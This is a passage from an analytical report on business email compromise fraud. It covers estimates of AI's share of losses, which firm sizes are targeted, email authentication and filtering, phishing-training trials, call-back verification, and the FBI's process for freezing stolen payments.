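The 40% and 14% match two published estimates of the share of BEC emails that AI writes, but the formula uses the share of losses they cause. If AI-written emails succeed more often, their share of losses will be larger than their share of emails. For example, if AI writes 14% of emails and each is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, with the same average payment, they cause about 20% of losses. The added loss is then about $199 million rather than $142 million.

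The value of *r* is the bigger unknown, because no experiment has measured it for payments. It also depends on who is using the AI. A criminal who writes poor English might gain a lot, while one who already writes fluently, or who controls the supplier's mailbox, might gain nothing. The table includes 4.5 only to show what the popular claim would imply. Using it would mean assuming that BEC criminals would otherwise have sent something like old spam, and that payments rise as much as clicks.

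The formula leaves out the second route. If AI-written emails work no better than human ones, *r* is 1 and the formula gives zero, even if AI lets criminals send twice as many. Replacing *r* with *r* × *v* includes this effect, where *v* is the factor by which AI multiplies the number of emails these criminals send. With *a* = 14%, *r* = 1 and *v* = 2, the added loss is about $213 million. This assumes that the extra emails go to equally promising targets and that the criminals can collect the money. If a shortage of mule accounts limits how much they can collect, the true figure could be close to zero.

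The formula also leaves out cloned voices, fake video calls, the use of AI to choose targets, and thefts that victims never reported to the FBI. It doesn't subtract the losses that AI-based email filters prevent.

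## Whether small businesses are the main targets

The Epoch Times article of May 2026 also described small businesses as the main targets of BEC. That could mean that small firms face the most attacks, fall for the fraud most often, lose the most money in total, or lose the most for their size. The evidence best supports the last of these. Criminals seem more likely to attack a given large company than a given small one, but there are so many small firms that most victims are probably small.

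### What the FBI figures leave out

The FBI's 2025 report can't be used to test any of these versions, because it doesn't break BEC down by firm size. Its BEC total also includes home buyers and local governments along with companies.

The average loss of about $123,000 per complaint doesn't help much in judging the size of the victims either. If large companies filed 5% of the complaints and lost $1.5 million each, they would account for about 61% of all BEC losses, and everyone else would have lost about $51,000 on average. The same average could also come from thousands of midsized firms that each lost close to $123,000.

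### Reasons to pick a small firm or a large one

A small firm has fewer people who might stop a false payment, and sometimes one person receives, approves and pays an invoice. Claire Rosenzweig, who runs the Better Business Bureau in the New York area, told Newsday that smaller companies often lack the cybersecurity support of larger ones, and that their bosses are more likely to email or text an employee directly. A text from the owner asking someone to pay a bill today would therefore look more normal in a company of eight people than in one of 10,000.

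Phone-based scams may also deceive people more easily. Verizon (2026), which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, reports that the median click rate in phishing simulations was 40% higher for voice and text attacks than for email. Business Victoria, an Australian state government website, adds in *How to protect your small business from AI scams* that people in small firms often do several jobs and may approve an invoice quickly.

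Large companies make bigger payments. Jean Leroux of Graphika, which monitors social networks, told Straight Arrow in *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* that compromising a chief financial officer brings a much bigger payout when it works. Large companies also publish more about their executives and deals, and they have more vendors for a criminal to impersonate. A clerk who handles hundreds of vendors is unlikely to know any of them as well as a small firm's bookkeeper knows a regular supplier.

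The AFP survey gives some support to the point about vendors. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that encountered payments fraud, 40% of those with more than 100 payment accounts named invoice fraud as a source, compared with 20% of those with fewer than 26 accounts. For fraud that came through a vendor or other outside partner, the figures were 33% and 10%. The group with more than 100 accounts had fewer than 100 respondents, so these numbers are rough.

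Some recent campaigns aimed at larger organizations. The million fake ServiceNow emails that Smalley reported on went to accounts payable departments, which a firm with one bookkeeper doesn't have. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the victims of the alleged fraud, by three men posing as executives and lawyers, included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a Massachusetts mutual fund company. According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies.

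AI could push criminals towards smaller firms by making tailored emails cheaper. If one such email in 1,000 leads to a payment, a criminal who spends $20 on each email must steal $20,000 per success to break even. At four cents an email, the break-even amount falls to $40. A firm that pays its suppliers $7,000 at a time would therefore be a poor target at $20 an email but a good one at four cents. If mule accounts were scarce, criminals would still have a reason to prefer large payments.

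### How often criminals attack

AFP's survey is the most detailed source on how attacks vary by company size. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, paid for it, though AFP takes sole responsibility for the questions and conclusions. The share of organizations that encountered BEC rose from 63% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, according to Nacha. The 74% may cover only organizations that had experienced some kind of payments fraud, because AFP labels a chart showing nearly the same figure that way. If so, about 56% of all respondents encountered BEC.

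| AFP's findings for 2025 | Revenue under $1 billion | Revenue of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced attempted or actual payments fraud | 67% | 81% |
| Of those, named BEC or other fraudulent email as a source | 72% | 75% |
| Of those that experienced payments fraud, lost money | 48% | 66% |
| Recovered none of the lost money | 24% | 19% |
| Recovered some, but less than 10% | 24% | 12% |

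Multiplying the first two rows suggests that about 48% of the smaller organizations and 61% of the larger ones faced fraud by email. U.S. Bank's *Fight the battle against payments fraud* gives the opposite impression when it warns that small staffs and weak controls attract criminals, but it also cites the AFP survey's finding that companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were slightly more susceptible to BEC.

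The organizations AFP calls smaller are mostly not small businesses, so its survey mostly compares big companies with very big ones. Only 7% of the 465 respondents, or about 33 people, worked for organizations with less than $50 million in revenue. AFP sent the survey to people with job titles such as treasurer and cash manager, which the shop-fitting firm doesn't have.

Insurance claims cover more small firms. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reports that businesses with over $100 million in revenue had a claims rate five times that of smaller ones in 2025. That rate includes every kind of cyber claim, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. BEC and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of the incidents. Part of the gap may also exist because some small firms don't claim, for instance when a loss is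 below their deductible.

Even if large firms were five times as likely as small ones to be victims, most victims would still be small firms, because there are so many more of them. If 2% of an insurer's 1,000 small customers and 10% of its 20 large customers made a claim each year, it would receive 20 claims from small firms and two from large ones. In the United States, firms with fewer than 500 employees make up more than 99% of businesses.

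For the same reason, a large share of victims doesn't show that criminals prefer small firms. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, a summary of Verizon's breach study, says that small organizations were 96% of ransomware victims. That figure doesn't cover BEC, and it is lower than small firms' share of all businesses. If Verizon's cases were representative, they would suggest that ransomware gangs hit large organizations more often than those organizations' share of all businesses would predict.

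### How often the fraud works

In AFP's survey, larger organizations that experienced payments fraud were more likely to lose money, by 66% to 48%. That doesn't make their staff easier to fool, because they probably face more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, a small firm that faces five attempts a year and falls for 10% of them has a 41% chance of losing money. A large company that faces 50 attempts and falls for only 2% has a 64% chance. These chances are close to AFP's results, even though the small firm is five times as likely to fall for each attempt.

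Settling this question would require success rates per attempt for firms of different sizes. AFP says that 20% of fraud attempts succeed, but it doesn't break that figure down by company revenue. The figure also can't be a rate per email, because the August ServiceNow campaign alone would then have produced about 200,000 payments. Perhaps treasurers count only the attempts that someone had to deal with.

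Columbia Bank (2026) gives a much higher estimate of small firms' losses. The bank and the research firm DHM Research conducted an online survey of 1,186 owners, executives and financial decision-makers at small and midsized American businesses. About 70% of the businesses had suffered fraud-related losses in the past year, according to Straight Arrow. Kathryn Albright, the bank's head of payments and deposits, said the figure had been 35% or 40% in past years and attributed the rise partly to AI.

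The 70% figure covers all fraud, which could include stolen cards and forged checks, and the survey didn't cover large companies. The figure is also more than twice the share of smaller organizations in AFP's survey that lost money to payments fraud, roughly 32%. The two surveys had different respondents and covered different things, which could explain much of the difference.

The near-doubling is harder to believe as a measure of crime. AFP found that overall payments fraud fell slightly in 2025, and BEC complaints to the FBI rose by only 15.5%. A change in the question or in who answered it could produce a jump like this. Albright's explanation may be partly right, but the survey didn't test it.

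### Total losses and losses for a firm's size

Coalition's figures give a rough idea of how total losses might divide between large and small businesses. Businesses with over $100 million in revenue lost $268,000 per claim on average, compared with $116,000 across all claims. They also had claims five times as often, so each one's expected yearly loss was at least 11 times that of a smaller policyholder. Smaller firms could still lose more in total if they outnumber the large ones by enough.

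American small businesses outnumber large ones by far more than 11 to 1. But many are one-person businesses that rarely pay a big invoice and may not resemble the firms that buy cyber insurance. Coalition's averages also cover all cyber claims, not just BEC, so either small or large businesses could account for most BEC losses.

Coalition's separate average for BEC, $27,000, is far below the FBI's $123,000, probably because Coalition counts stolen payments as funds transfer fraud, where the average loss was $141,000. About half of those funds transfer claims began with BEC. In 2025, funds transfer claims became 18% less frequent even though BEC claims became 15% more frequent.

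The same theft takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Coalition's average of $268,000 is at most 0.27% of annual revenue for a business in its top revenue group. If the shop-fitting firm takes in $4 million a year, any loss above about $10,700 is a larger share than that, and the $48,000 invoice is 1.2% of its revenue.

Small firms often lose enough for this to matter. In 2025, small businesses made 2,228 reports to Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam reporting service, and 287 of them involved stolen money. Business Victoria puts the total loss at A$9.5 million, an average of about A$33,000 per theft. False billing was the most common scam reported, but investment scams took the most money, so a typical invoice fraud may have cost less than that average.

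Small firms also seem to get less of their money back. AFP's press release *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) says they are "much more likely to absorb the full financial loss", but the survey only weakly supports this. In it, 24% of smaller organizations and 19% of larger ones recovered nothing, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this size. The better evidence is that 48% of smaller organizations recovered either nothing or less than a tenth of their losses, compared with 31% of larger ones.

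Some small firms may not survive a large loss. In BNN Bloomberg's *New era of cybercrime leaves small businesses vulnerable to sophisticated attacks* (2026), Charles Finlay, who heads a cybersecurity center at Toronto Metropolitan University, says that "a significant percentage" don't survive a serious cyberattack. He gives no number there, and he may mean attacks that shut down a firm's computers for weeks, which a false invoice doesn't do.

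### An electrical contractor, a beach town and a multinational

Abtron Electric and Automation, an eight-person company in Stratford, Ontario, lost C$36,070 in 2026. Criminals joined an email conversation between the company and a longtime supplier, using an address with one extra letter, and asked for future payments to go to a different Canadian bank account. The owner's wife, who is also his business partner, wrote to them for nearly two months and made five payments averaging about C$7,200.

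The owner, Jeff Diebolt, told Foran (2026), in *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam*, that the emails had the same signature and logo as the ones the company was used to. The criminals knew about the conversation, so they had probably broken into somebody's mailbox and could have copied both from there. Foran reports that neither Abtron's bank nor the receiving bank had been able to help Diebolt recover the money, which he said was meant for things like wages and Christmas bonuses. The loss comes to about C$4,500 for each person in the company, which would be C$45 million for a company of 10,000 people.

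Neither account of the case gives any sign that the criminals used AI. BNN Bloomberg follows Abtron's story with a paragraph about a new era of cybercrime "fuelled by advances in artificial intelligence", so a reader could easily assume that the fraud involved AI.

Surfside Beach, a small town in South Carolina, lost $545,000 during a routine infrastructure project. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how criminals told the town by email to pay by ACH instead of by check. They used two lookalike domains, one for each side of the conversation. One replaced a lowercase "l" with an "i". Domain names ignore case, so the criminals could display the "i" as a capital, which looks like an "l" in many fonts. The other domain had an added "s".

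With both addresses, the criminals could intercept and redirect messages in each direction. The two sides didn't discover this until 45 days later. Kroll, which sells help with BEC cases, says that AI is speeding up such attacks in general, but doesn't report any use of it in Surfside Beach. The town's case is also weak evidence about small businesses, because a public body with a small staff can have construction bills as large as a big company's.

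The best-known large loss is a fraud that Hong Kong police described in 2024. A finance worker sent $25 million to criminals who had used a deepfake video to pose as the company's chief financial officer. Police didn't name the company, but the engineering firm Arup later said it was the victim. Police reported the use of AI in this case, but to fake a video rather than to write an email.

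## How a fraudulent payment request is caught before money moves

A fraudulent payment request has to get past the mail system, the person who reads it, and any checks the company makes before paying. Better writing helps the criminal most in deceiving the reader. It helps less against the mail system, which can also check where a message came from, and it doesn't affect what the real supplier says if someone phones to confirm the request.

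### How mail systems check the sender

Email authentication relies on three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They check the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, rather than the sender's identity.

An email carries two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the "From" line. The other is a return address, which mail servers use to report failed deliveries. The two don't have to match, so a criminal can put someone else's address in the "From" line and use his own as the return address.

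SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers authorized to send its mail. The receiving server then checks whether a message came from one of them (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). But SPF checks the envelope address, so a criminal can pass by putting his own domain in that address.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature to the message on behalf of a domain, and the receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain's owner has published. This ties the message to the domain that signed it, but again the criminal can sign with a domain of his own.

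DMARC connects these results to the address the reader sees. Under *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Two domains normally match if they belong to the same organization. The Internet Engineering Task Force published this version of DMARC and moved the protocol onto its formal standards track on May 20, 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

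The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" means the owner states no preference, "quarantine" means the owner considers the messages suspicious, and "reject" means the owner considers the use of the domain invalid. Receiving mail systems don't have to follow the policy.

The shop-fitting firm's protection against forged emails from Dave therefore depends largely on the policy published by his employer, the timber supplier. If that policy is "none", a forgery may well reach the bookkeeper. The supplier has reason to hesitate over "reject", because genuine messages sometimes fail the checks too. For example, if it sends bills through an outside invoicing service that isn't set up correctly, customers' mail systems might refuse real invoices.

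The table shows how the checks treat four ways of posing as Dave, who writes from the invented domain timber.example. The results are for a criminal who has set up all three standards for any domain he owns, which is easy to do.

| How the criminal poses as Dave | Domain that SPF or DKIM can confirm | Matches the "From" domain? | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges an address at timber.example | At most, the criminal's own | No | Fail |
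| Registers the lookalike tirnber.example | tirnber.example | Yes | Pass |
| Takes over Dave's mailbox | timber.example | Yes | Pass |
| Puts Dave's name on an unrelated address | The unrelated domain | Yes | Pass |

The lookalike domain, tirnber.example, has "rn" where the real domain has "m". A message from it passes DMARC because it came from the domain it claims. A message from Dave's hijacked mailbox passes because the supplier's own mail system sent it. Herr and Levine note that DMARC doesn't address similar-looking domains or misuse of the display name, and that a pass doesn't guarantee a message is safe.

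A company can also use DMARC on its own domain. If the shop-fitting firm publishes a "reject" policy and its mail system enforces it, an outsider will have a much harder time emailing the bookkeeper from the owner's exact address. The criminal can still use the owner's name with a different address, as in the August 2026 ServiceNow campaign, which was sent through third-party mail services.

### What filters can still use

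Filters also examine the message itself. The simplest filters store a hash, a short code calculated from the text of each known scam email, and block any later message with the same hash. Changing one word changes the hash. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) argues that language models make this method obsolete, because criminals can use them to generate endless differently worded emails that make the same request. Criminals can also defeat simple text matching without AI by inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets.

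Plenty of criminals still send identical copies, so it is probably too strong to call matching emails against earlier copies obsolete. The method was never much use against the most targeted BEC, because an email written for one bookkeeper has no earlier copy to match.

More advanced filters also have trouble with AI-written text. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that AI-written spear phishing could get past detectors based on fixed rules, on selected features of an email and on language models. The researchers built a test set of 14,672 such emails from 681 people's public profiles. They also say safeguards in the writing model are unlikely to help, because the model receives only a request for a polite, personalized invitation.

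Their own detector, PiMRef, looks for claims in an email that outside information contradicts. If a message claims to come from ServiceNow, for example, a detector can compare the sender's domain with the company's real one, however well the message is written. This works less well with a hijacked mailbox, because the sender's domain is genuine. The false claim is then the bank account number, which a detector could catch only if it had a reliable record of the supplier's account.

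Other warning signs are in the addresses and domains a message uses. In the August campaign that Microsoft described, replies went to an address different from the sender's, on a domain the criminals had registered only days earlier. A filter can also learn who usually writes to whom. If the bookkeeper has corresponded with timber.example for years, a first message from tirnber.example about an unpaid invoice should stand out. In *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, an article for the bank Wells Fargo, Khilnani recommends filters that analyze behavior in this way.

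If the criminal is writing from Dave's real mailbox, almost the only unusual thing about the email is the request to change bank details. Real suppliers sometimes make that request too, so a filter that blocked every such email would block genuine ones.

Some mail systems can remove a message after delivery if they later identify it as fraudulent. Microsoft lists this as one way its software dealt with the August campaign, so some of the emails presumably reached inboxes. Removal helps only if nobody has acted on the message yet. In the shop-fitting example, the bookkeeper changes the supplier's details soon after reading the email, so deleting the email the next day wouldn't undo the change.

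### What the reader can still notice

Companies have long told staff to look for bad spelling and grammar. Khilnani warns that this is no longer enough. Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant at BDO, told the Journal of Accountancy that the old emails were "really sophomoric" and that AI has made them more accurate.

The same article describes an email that appeared to come from the chief executive of a privately held investment management firm and asked Rumbi Petrozzello, a board member, to make a payment. The email included a long exchange between the chief executive and the finance chief below the request, with accurate details about the firm. She called it "very convincing". The article presents the email as a sign of how far scammers have come with AI, but says nobody can tell exactly how the criminal wrote it.

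Clean grammar is not good evidence that a payment request is genuine, since IC3 was already describing well-worded fraudulent requests in 2016. Grammatical mistakes are still worth noticing, because some criminals make them.

Pressure may be a less useful warning sign than many people assume. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent more than 13,000 test emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies. Emails that used urgency or authority worked no better than others. Appeals to helpfulness and emails that seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better. One email, styled as a reply about a "quick approval", fooled 10.6% of recipients, about twice the average.

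### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

Many companies train their staff to make up for weak filters. Ho, Mirian and colleagues' *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, presented in May 2025, is a careful recent test of this training, covering 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system.

Between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent each employee one fake phishing email in each of eight months, drawn from a set of ten. An employee failed by clicking the link. The researchers randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In four groups, employees who failed saw a training page. The page was either generic or about the email they had just clicked on, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

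On average across the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked. After adjusting for which emails people received and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. For every 1,000 emails, training would prevent about 17 clicks, and about 120 would still occur.

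The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

The staff also had to take a yearly online security course, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that it helped. People who had just finished it failed about as often as people who had taken it more than a year before.

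The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the training pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People also saw a page only after clicking. In a typical month about 90% of staff didn't click, so much of each "trained" group had received little or no training, especially early on. The 1.7-point difference therefore measures the effect of running such a program, and the effect on someone who studies the material could be larger.

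There is some evidence that interactive training helps. Staff who completed an assigned interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who were assigned one but didn't complete it. People who finish an optional exercise may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed the plain-text training did no better than those who didn't.

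UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* wrongly describes the main result as a comparison between employees who completed the training and those who did not. The randomized comparison was between staff assigned to training and staff assigned to none, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone finished the training.

### The case for training

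SC Media asked KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital system's yearly course, to respond. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, KnowBe4's Roger Grimes admits to a bias and calls such studies limited. He says training works when companies run it as KnowBe4 recommends, with tests at least monthly, and that its customers' click rates fall from more than 30% to under 5%.

The hospital system tested its staff about once a month, so frequency can't explain much of the disagreement. Grimes's figures also have no control group. A company that first sent an email like the vacation one and later one like the Outlook email could record a drop from 31% to 2% even if nobody learned anything. KnowBe4 has data on far more people than the San Diego trial, but a bigger sample doesn't make up for the lack of a control group.

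Another training company, Beauceron Security, argues more convincingly in *Why Bad Awareness Training Fails* that the trial shows only that badly delivered training fails. The ten-second sessions are consistent with this. But Ho and colleagues tested the kind of training that companies commonly buy, so the result still matters to most companies.

Mandatory training might do better. In the European study, anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to work, and the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Tóth and colleagues credit the training, but they had no untrained group either. Individual test emails fooled from 0 to 36% of recipients, so a change in the mix of emails could have caused some of the fall.

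They also report that about 70% of employees who failed once never failed again. This isn't evidence that the employees learned, because chance alone would produce it. If training did nothing and each of ten emails had a 5.1% chance of fooling any given employee (the study's average), about 78% of the employees who failed at all would have failed exactly once.

Training can even make staff more likely to click on phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an earlier trial at a large company, in which 801 people with access to voluntary training clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 without it. The researchers suspect that some staff felt protected by the company's systems. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyzes 17 test campaigns on 19,341 university employees. Clicking in one test and seeing the training page seemed to raise the chance of clicking in the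 next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that encouraged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase.

The San Diego trial is the best of this evidence, and it suggests that companies shouldn't expect much from the usual training. But like the experiments with AI-written emails, it measured clicks, not payments, so the bookkeeper could do very well on these tests and still pay the criminal.

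Ho and colleagues suggest spending on technical measures instead, such as physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These make it harder to steal Dave's password and take over his mailbox. But the supplier has to use them, and they don't stop emails from lookalike domains.

### Checking the payment instead of the email

Training could instead teach the bookkeeper what to do whenever a supplier changes its bank details, however genuine the email seems. Khilnani points out that a payment authorized by a deceived employee can look just like any other, so a company can't rely on its bank to catch the fraud.

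The most useful precaution is a call-back check, which means phoning the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the request. Suppose a bookkeeper gets an email asking her to send a supplier's $48,000 payment to a new account. She calls the number in the supplier's record and asks whether the company has changed banks. The supplier says it hasn't, so she doesn't send the money. The call works equally well against a forged address, a lookalike domain and a hijacked mailbox, because it confirms the request without relying on email.

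It is also cheap. A firm with 100 suppliers, of which five change banks in a year, would need to make five calls.

A simple formula shows how call-backs interact with better emails. Let *N* be the number of fraudulent requests, *b* the share that staff believe and *c* the share of believed requests that a call-back stops. Then

fraudulent payments = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose criminals send 1,000 requests, staff believe 10% of them, and call-backs stop 90% of those. Call-backs then cut the number of fraudulent payments from 100 to 10. If AI doubles the share of requests that staff believe, there are 200 fraudulent payments without call-backs and 20 with them. Thefts still double, but 20 is far fewer than the 100 that got through without call-backs before the emails improved.

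This assumes that a convincing email doesn't make staff less likely to call. If they trust the email and skip half the calls, *c* falls to 45% and there are 110 fraudulent payments. The check should therefore be required for every change of bank details, not only when an email seems suspicious.

I know of no trial of call-backs like the San Diego one, so the numbers in this example are invented.

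Two-person approval means one employee sets up a payment or a change and another approves it. Khilnani recommends that they use separate computers, which would also make it harder for a criminal who has broken into one computer to do both steps. The shop-fitting firm already had two people involved, but the owner recognized the order, which was genuine, and checking it gave him no information about the account. His approval would have helped if the payment screen had shown that the account was new and he had refused to approve the payment without a record of the call.

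A waiting period for changed bank details gives people time to discover a fraud. In the example, the wire went out two days after the email. A ten-day wait wouldn't have been enough, because the supplier didn't ask about the money for three weeks. The firm would also need to check the change during the wait, for example by sending a letter to the supplier's usual postal address. Emailing Dave wouldn't be safe, since a criminal with access to his mailbox could reply. If the invoice falls due during the wait, the firm can pay into the old account.

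Some banks can also check whether the name on an account matches the payee. Britain has had such a system, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. In the United States, a bank can generally credit a wire by account number alone. If the bookkeeper's bank checked the name, it would probably find that the new account belonged to a stranger rather than the timber supplier. The check would expose an ordinary mule account, but not one that a criminal had opened under a company name very close to the supplier's. A criminal could also explain the mismatch in advance by writing that a finance company now collects payments for the supplier.

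All these checks depend on accurate supplier records. In the Journal of Accountancy, Marks and another forensic accountant, Clay Kniepmann, advise companies to review their supplier lists. Marks suggests looking for suppliers that share a bank account, which could reveal a fake one.

### How the checks fail

The easiest mistake when checking a payment request is to call the number in the email, because a fraudulent message can include a signature with a real contact's name and the criminal's phone number. The Journal of Accountancy reports that some criminals now set up AI voice agents to answer such calls, so a professional-sounding answer doesn't prove the request is real. A criminal could also announce a new phone number in March and a new bank in April, when the false number would already be on file. The firm therefore needs to verify changes to contact details as well, using the old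 number.

A good procedure can fail when the approver is in a hurry. Suppose the email arrives late on a Friday, saying that the supplier will stop deliveries unless it gets paid today, and Dave doesn't pick up the phone. The bookkeeper might pay now and plan to call on Monday. Khilnani advises putting verification ahead of speed, but that works only if the owner accepts late payments and doesn't blame the bookkeeper for them.

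The call can also fail when it reaches an honest supplier, because criminals sometimes deceive both sides, as they did with the town of Surfside Beach and the company it was paying. If they had told the company to expect a switch to electronic payment, someone there might have confirmed the switch over the phone. Asking the supplier to read out its account number is safer than asking whether it has changed banks, because the number won't match the one in the fraudulent request.

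Even that can fail. A criminal posing as the supplier's head office may have persuaded Dave's accounts department that customers should now pay into a new account, in which case the department will read out the criminal's account number in good faith. Checking the account name or calling head office might still catch this.

### Cloned voices, fake video and the Arup case

A cloned voice is most useful to a criminal who makes the call himself. Khilnani warns that it takes only a few video or audio clips to imitate a real person. If "Dave" calls the bookkeeper to confirm his own email, the familiar voice is weak evidence that he is Dave. If she hangs up and dials the number on file, the cloned voice won't help the criminal unless he also controls Dave's phone line.

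Marks suggests testing what a possible impersonator knows about social and professional events. This could expose a careless impersonator, but a criminal who has read the real person's email may know about events such as a daughter's wedding.

The $25 million fraud against Arup in 2024 shows the risk of trusting a call that the criminal arranged. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing, according to Hong Kong police. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, put the doubts aside and made a series of payments.

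The employee was right to suspect the message and tried to confirm it. But the people who sent the message also controlled the call, so the call could not verify the request, however many colleagues seemed to be on it. The employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office separately, after the money had gone.

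## What happens after the money is sent

A victim who discovers the fraud after paying, as the Arup employee did, can still get money back if a bank freezes it before the criminals move it on. Recovery depends mostly on how the victim paid and how soon someone reports the fraud, and no longer on how well the criminal wrote the email.

### Bank transfers, not cryptocurrency

Sources disagree about whether the FBI's 86% figure for how BEC victims paid refers to wires and ACH or to cryptocurrency. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a law firm's summary for the payments industry, attributes the 86% to cryptocurrency and only 7% to wires and ACH. It concludes that BEC criminals have largely moved from the banking system to cryptocurrency, where stolen money is harder to recover.

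In the FBI's tables, only about 6% of BEC complaints mention cryptocurrency, and they account for $83.8 million, or 2.7% of BEC losses. Carr (2026) says in *How a 'Quick Favor' Email Can Redirect a Client’s Refund* that most of the money moved by wire.

When money is sent by bank transfer, the receiving bank can freeze the account, but a victim who sends cryptocurrency to a criminal's own wallet has no institution to ask for a freeze. An ACH payment also usually takes longer to arrive than a wire, so a victim who notices the same day may still be able to stop it.

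### Through the mule account and onward

In October 2018, Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in Webster, New York, received an email with new bank details from a fraudster posing as its steel supplier, Olympic Steel. Studco then sent four ACH payments totaling $558,868.71 to a mule account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union in Newport News, Virginia.

The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer who had answered a job advertisement. She thought she was working as an assistant to real estate professionals and had agreed to use her own account for the job, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer, 2025). An account like hers is useful to criminals because it has years of ordinary history.

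On October 25, two wires that Taylor tried to send overseas set off a sanctions alert, and the credit union cancelled them. It also tried to suspend her future wires but apparently failed. Two more payments from Studco, worth over $150,000, arrived in November. Taylor withdrew some of that money and wired the rest to the scammers. Studco's president alerted the credit union on November 21, seven weeks after the first email, and nobody recovered any of the money.

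Larger sums can pass through many accounts. In January 2023, a Massachusetts workers' union lost $6.4 million after an email that seemed to come from its investment manager. The criminals moved the money through intermediary accounts, some in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Nigeria, according to The Sun Nigeria's *US cracks down on Nigeria-linked email scam, recovers millions*. Each transfer adds another bank to contact and may involve another country's laws.

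FinCEN (2026) says it has the best chance of stopping or recovering a wire when law enforcement learns of the fraud within 72 hours. The shop-fitting firm took three weeks to discover that it had been defrauded. If the bookkeeper had phoned the supplier the day after paying to ask whether the money had arrived, she would have discovered the fraud while most of the money might still have been in the mule account. It is better to call before paying, but a call after a first payment to a new account takes little effort and gives the payer a second chance to catch the fraud.

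### The Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The Financial Fraud Kill Chain is the FBI's procedure for asking banks to freeze stolen money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* describe how it works:

1. The victim contacts the bank that sent the payment and asks it to recall the money. The victim also requests a hold harmless letter or letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if returning the money turns out to be a mistake.
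2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, including the details of the receiving account.
3. IC3's software forwards viable complaints to its Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in February 2018. The team checks that each complaint is complete and meets certain thresholds.
4. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
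5. If the money has already moved to a second account and the team learns where, it asks that bank for a freeze too. The FBI calls this a "second hop".
6. If the money went abroad, the team passes the case to FinCEN, the responsible FBI office overseas and a field office in the United States. FinCEN then encourages its counterpart agency in the other country to stop the payment and send the money back.

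These are requests, though one from the FBI may get more attention than one from a victim. When the home buyers who wired $449,000 in August 2025 discovered the fraud, their attorneys tried without success to contact the receiving bank. After the Recovery Asset Team asked for a freeze, the bank reported that the full amount was still in the account and on hold. The FBI doesn't say whether the bank had placed the hold before the team's request.

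The FBI's descriptions don't give the current thresholds. In 2019, the international process required a wire of at least $50,000, sent within the last 72 hours, and a recall notice from the bank, according to the American Land Title Association's notice *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019). The FBI now tells victims to file a complaint regardless of the amount.

### What the kill chain froze in 2025

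The FBI started the process 3,900 times in 2025. It doesn't publish the amount of attempted theft in international cases, but that amount is the total minus the domestic figure.

| | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $832,965,941 | $507,042,623 | 61% |
| International | 326 | $330,953,905 | $171,970,560 | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,163,919,846 | $679,013,183 | 58% |

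International cases were much larger, at about $1 million each compared with $233,000 for domestic ones.

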